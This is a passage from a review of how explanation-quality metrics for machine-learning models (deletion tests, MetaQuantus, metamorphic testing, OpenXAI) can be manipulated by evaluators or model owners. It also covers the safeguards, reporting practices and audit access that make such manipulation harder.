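| 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| Mean resilience rank of A | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Mean resilience rank of B | 0.33 | 0.17 |

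A beats B under two of the three settings in both comparisons. But B leads overall once C and D are included, because in the one setting where A loses, it now ranks three places below B instead of one. An author who preferred B could add C and D and describe the comparison as more thorough. Reporting how often each method beats each of the others would avoid this, since C and D have no effect on whether A beats B.

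An author can manipulate the list of settings in much the same way. If setting 3 replaces pixels with a blur, the author could add two slightly different blurs that rank the methods in the same order. In the two-method comparison, B would then win under three of the five settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen feasible set could make manipulation worse.

### Comparing with a random or reversed explanation

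A faithfulness score of 0.4 means little if almost any explanation of the same image would also score 0.4. Evaluators often also score a random explanation for comparison. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) suggests using the original explanation in reverse order instead.

To reverse an explanation, the evaluator gives the lowest score to the feature that had the highest, the second-lowest score to the feature that had the second-highest, and so on. For example, (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) becomes (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1). The evaluator then calculates

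quality gap = score of the explanation − score of the reversed explanation.

If high scores are good, a clearly positive gap suggests that the explanation is better than most alternatives. A gap near zero suggests that the order of the features hardly affects the score.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested this with a version of Pixel Flipping on two small datasets, with 10 and 9 features, where they could score every possible ranking (3,628,800 per input in the first dataset). On the first dataset, the gap put about 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the original score. The evaluator would need more than six random explanations to do as well.

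The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On ImageNet, agreement was measured with Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Using the reversed explanation instead of a single random one raised the correlation by 0.11 to 0.15 when the explanations ranked blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 when they ranked single pixels. It made almost no difference for Faithfulness Correlation, a metric whose scores vary a lot from run to run.

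Part of the advantage also comes from how they set up the random comparison. They must have drawn new random explanations for each explanation they scored, because subtracting the same number from every score cannot change the order. Using one shared set of random explanations for each image would therefore preserve the order, and would let an evaluator spread the computation across all the methods.

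Either baseline can reveal a score that is high for the wrong reason. A uniform map can have a high relevance mass accuracy if the object is large, but its quality gap is zero because reversing the map leaves it unchanged. A random baseline would also help expose the case detector, which gave high scores even to randomly chosen words. Readers who saw those scores would not take a similar score for another explanation as evidence that it was good.

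But a dot in the centre of every image would still do well in the pointing game, because its reversed version points somewhere else and usually misses the object.

Comparing an explanation with its reverse does not prevent manipulation, because the evaluator can still change which one scores better by choosing the replacement values. In the deletion test on f = 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 2, an explanation that ranks a first beats its reverse by 1 when both inputs are replaced with 0, but loses by 1.4 when a is replaced with 0.8 and b with 0.

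### Testing the metric before using it

The reliability scores for the repaired randomisation tests came from MetaQuantus, a procedure for testing metrics that Hedström and colleagues published in 2023. The evaluator disturbs either the image or the model's weights and checks how the metric responds. The disturbance can be minor, leaving the predicted class unchanged, or disruptive, changing it. For images, their examples are uniform noise between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor disturbance and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one.

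A good metric should do four things:

| Disturbance | Scores for each method | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Stay about the same | The methods keep their ranks |
| Disruptive | Change clearly | The new scores are worse than the originals |

The evaluator compares the scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, whose p-value is usually low when two sets of scores differ systematically. It records p for the minor disturbance and 1 − p for the disruptive one. For the order, the evaluator calculates the share of cases with the desired result. The final score is the average of the four parts, so it lies between 0 and 1.

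Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on ImageNet. Pixel Flipping and the MPRT did best, with averages of 0.70, and Faithfulness Correlation did worst, with 0.48. There is no pass mark. No metric reached 1, but that score is hardly realistic. If a minor disturbance changes the scores purely at random, the p-value averages about 0.5, which limits the final score to about 0.88. Most of the metrics scored about 0.5 on that part.

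The separate parts can be more informative than the average. In one of the two disruptive tests, Max-Sensitivity changed clearly but got worse in only 2.3% of cases. The explanations nearly always looked at least as robust as before, even though the disturbance had changed the prediction.

Even a metric that measures the wrong thing can get a high score. For example, a fake metric could ignore the explanation and return the model's confidence in the class it originally predicted. A minor disturbance would barely change this value, and every explanation method would tie, so their order would stay the same. A disruptive disturbance would nearly always lower the value. The fake metric would therefore score almost the maximum on at least three of the four parts, or roughly 0.75 overall, which is higher than the average for any of the ten real metrics. Tests with known answers, such as the Perfect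 Explanation Test, check validity more directly but only in artificial cases.

MetaQuantus is still useful against manipulation because it lets evaluators justify a metric's settings without considering which explanation method scores best. Hedström and colleagues suggest using it to choose a metric's settings as well as the metric. An author could pick the most reliable group size and replacement before comparing methods. Repeating each disturbance five times and running the whole procedure three times, as Hedström and colleagues did, takes about 60 extra evaluations of every explanation.

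### Reporting more than one explanation method

An author who wants a model's explanations to seem stable can choose the explanation method that makes them look most stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, demonstrate this on chest X-rays. They trained three networks to tell normal lungs from four conditions, first training only the final part of each network and then fine-tuning more of its layers. They compared the explanations from before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

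Their main measure was how far the highlighted areas overlapped, where 1 means complete overlap. They used two relatives of Grad-CAM:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.710 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.451 |

InceptionV3 ranked first with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 ranked first with Grad-CAM++. The difference between the methods was largest for COVID-19 images, where InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. An author could report only one method's results without saying anything false.

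Elangovan and Ting want journals and conferences to require results from at least two explanation methods with different mathematical foundations. They also want benchmarks to report the variance between methods:

variance = the average of (score with each method − average score)²

The variance between the two methods' scores is 0.0045 for InceptionV3 and 0.00002 for DenseNet201. They recommend DenseNet201 because the choice of method barely affects its results, but InceptionV3 has the higher average score. A network that scored 0.1 with both methods would have a variance of zero, so the variance is useful only alongside the scores. Even when the table includes both, an author can choose whether to emphasise the average, the worst score or the variance.

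High stability may also not be desirable here. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so a faithful explanation may have to change too. An edge detector ignores the network entirely, so it would have an overlap of 1 with every network. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ also both use gradients at a late layer, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the results would vary with a very different method such as KernelSHAP. An author who could choose any two methods might pick two that usually agree.

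### Checking how explanations and predictions relate

Software testers often do not know a program's correct output, but they may know how two outputs should relate. For example, a tester may not know the shortest route between two towns, but if all the roads run both ways, the shortest route back should have the same length. Checking such relations is called metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies it to explanations.

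They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, one about house prices in California and one about the quality of red wines. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 for the houses and 27 for the wines. They then explained 50 predictions per dataset with SHAP and LIME, changed features by a fixed amount, and recorded how often five expected relations failed:

| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
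|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-scoring feature affects the prediction more than the lowest-scoring one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each model responds more to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Low-scoring features have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
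| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations contained information about the models. The average rank correlation between the features' scores and their effects was between 0.29 and 0.71, compared with about zero for random scores. But the sizes of the scores were much less reliable than their order. The third relation failed in most cases, which suggests that when two similar models get different explanations, the difference often comes from the explanation method. Such disagreements occurred in at most 12% of comparisons.

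These relations test for slopes, so some correct explanations can fail them. For f = 3a + b at a = 1 and b = 5, the contribution scores (3, 5) rank b first, but raising a by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, while raising b by 0.1 raises it by only 0.1. The contribution scores therefore fail the first and last relations, while the slope scores (3, 1) pass both. SHAP calculates contributions, so some of its failures may follow from its definition. Spieker and colleagues say that a failed relation calls for further analysis and does not prove the explanation wrong.

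The last relation can catch the trick of adding a large constant to every feature's score, which improves some robustness metrics. Adding 1,000 to the slope scores (3, 1) gives (1003, 1001), which implies that the two features have almost equal effects, when one effect is three times the other. Multiplying every score by 0.001 would pass because it leaves the proportions unchanged.

The evaluator still has to decide how much to change each feature and how large an effect counts as "almost none". Spieker and colleagues chose the size of the change after preliminary experiments and did not test many alternatives. A dishonest model owner could also make the model respond differently to the altered inputs, as in the attacks on LIME and KernelSHAP.

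### Fixing settings in advance and publishing them

Suppose three equally good methods each have a one-in-three chance of coming first under any setting. If an author fixes one setting before seeing any results, their preferred method wins a third of the time. If the author can try nine settings and report the best, it wins under at least one of them 97% of the time. Real settings resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but the advantage could still be large.

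A dated public plan stops the author from changing the settings after seeing the results. But if the dataset is public, as MNIST is, the author can still search privately for favourable settings before publishing the plan. The plan would be much more convincing if the final test used images or models the author had never had access to.

The drawback is that the author may be stuck with a bad choice, such as replacing pixels with black on images with a black background. Some tuning is reasonable, as long as it uses separate data and a criterion such as the MetaQuantus score. The author also needs to justify the choice of metric, and could do so before calculating any scores by using Dembinsky and colleagues' framework, which sorts metrics by the type of explanation, the context of the evaluation and the property of interest.

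Publishing the details lets other people find mistakes as well as manipulation. The reversed fidelity formula in the Trust Score came to light because the paper printed both the formula and enough results to check it. The cause of the strange result in the Random Output Test remains a guess because the paper left out several settings. A useful report would include

- the software, its version and every setting, including the defaults
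- the rule for choosing images, and the random seeds
- the score for each image, not only the average
- every setting, metric and competitor that the author tried, including those left out of the paper.

The last item matters most for detecting selective reporting but is also the hardest to check. A reader can rerun published code and get the published numbers without learning that the author discarded eight other tables. The other items are easy to provide unless the model or data are confidential.

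### Shared toolkits and benchmarks

A common toolkit such as Quantus removes some of the differences between papers by giving researchers the same code for many metrics. Its six families of metrics have also become a common vocabulary. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine types of data such as text and images, bases its own classification of evaluation criteria on them. But evaluators who use Quantus still choose the model, data and settings. Naming the toolkit also matters, because Quantus and Captum normalise Max-Sensitivity differently.

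A benchmark can fix more of these choices in advance. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) provides datasets, trained models, explanation methods, metrics and public leaderboards. Because the models are supplied, researchers cannot train one that favours their own method. It also includes a random explanation as a baseline. The first release covered only data in tables, such as loan applications and medical records.

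Fixing the choices does not make them neutral. One of the benchmark's tests compares explanations with a "ground truth" for logistic regression, a simple model with one coefficient per feature. These are some of the rank correlations on a dataset about home-equity loans:

| Method | Rank correlation with the ground truth |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 |
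| SHAP | 0.291 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.291 |
| Random scores | 0.002 |

The gradient scores perfectly, which suggests that the ground truth is the set of coefficients. If so, the test defines importance as slope, and the only right explanation of f = 3a + b is (3, 1). Methods that measure contributions must then do badly, even when they measure them correctly. Integrated Gradients also scores perfectly, which suggests that the benchmark uses the version that does not multiply by the input, since the usual version would measure contributions.

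A user of the leaderboard could easily conclude that SHAP is a poor method, when the result mostly reflects a definition. But everyone can see the definition and argue about it, which is harder when each paper uses its own.

A public leaderboard also gives authors a fixed target to tune their methods towards. Benchmark organisers could make this tuning much harder by generating new data after authors submit their methods. OpenXAI includes a synthetic data generator that could be used for this. It places records in well-separated clusters, makes the features independent, and randomly chooses which features determine the label in each cluster. Independence matters because a model could otherwise rely on a feature that is merely correlated with the right one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an accurate model must rely on the intended features. But a method that does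 well on such tidy data may do worse on real records.

Seth and Sankarapu call for metrics that resist tampering and adapt to fields such as healthcare and finance. These aims conflict because every option for adapting a metric is a setting that somebody can choose to their advantage. A regulator could reduce the conflict by fixing the settings for each use, such as explaining refused loans.

### Who evaluates, and what an auditor needs

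Many comparisons, including some that favoured RISE and LRP, come from people with a stake in the result. An evaluator with no stake has less reason to search for a favourable setting. Removing the methods' names from the maps before scoring them would also help, although a coarse Grad-CAM map is easy to recognise.

It is difficult for an evaluator to stay independent when the company under evaluation pays for the work. The company could approach several evaluators and hire the one whose usual settings favour it, which would be much like choosing the settings itself. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluator.

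Elangovan and Ting also propose that makers of medical AI name their explanation method when they apply for approval, and that regulators require new tests if the method changes. This would stop a maker from getting approval with one method and then switching to another. It would not stop the maker from rerunning a random method such as LIME until it produced a convenient explanation, unless the rules also fixed the random seed.

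The measures differ in what they cost and in how much an outside auditor has to see:

| Measure | Manipulation it makes harder | Main cost | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean resilience rank | Reporting only the best setting | Many more runs of the model | For deletion tests, the explanations and the ability to query the model |
| Random or reversed baseline | Presenting an ordinary score as a good one | At least one more calculation per explanation | The same access as for the metric |
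| MetaQuantus | Choosing an unreliable metric or setting | Dozens of repeats | The explanation method, and the weights for half of the tests |
| Several explanation methods | Choosing the method that makes a model look best | More explanations to compute | Queries for LIME and KernelSHAP, the weights for gradient methods |
| Metamorphic testing | Giving scores that do not match the model's responses | Several queries per prediction | The explanations and queries, plus other accurate models for two of the relations |
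| Settings fixed in advance | Changing the test after seeing the results | A bad choice may be hard to correct | A dated plan and unused test data |
| Published settings and code | Hiding a choice or a mistake | Time, and possible loss of confidentiality | The code, data and individual scores |
| Independent evaluation | Testing one's own method on favourable terms | Fees, and access for outsiders | Everything that the chosen metrics require |

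An auditor who has only a finished explanation can measure its complexity or compare it with a segmentation mask, but cannot test whether it is faithful to the model. If the auditor can also query the model, they can run deletion and metamorphic tests and produce independent LIME or KernelSHAP explanations. But a model owner who can recognise test inputs can still cheat, and detecting that requires real records and many more queries.

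Access to the weights and the rest of the system lets an auditor run randomisation tests and makes a hidden detector much easier to find. Even then, the auditor may need an earlier version of the model to see that retraining has changed its explanations.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent, and Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulators need standard metrics to judge whether companies comply. Regulators would also have to check that the audited model is the one in use. They could record a digital fingerprint of its weights file during the audit and later compare it with the deployed file's fingerprint. To find out whether a company had picked the most convenient of several explanations, they would need a log of every explanation it generated, including those it never sent.
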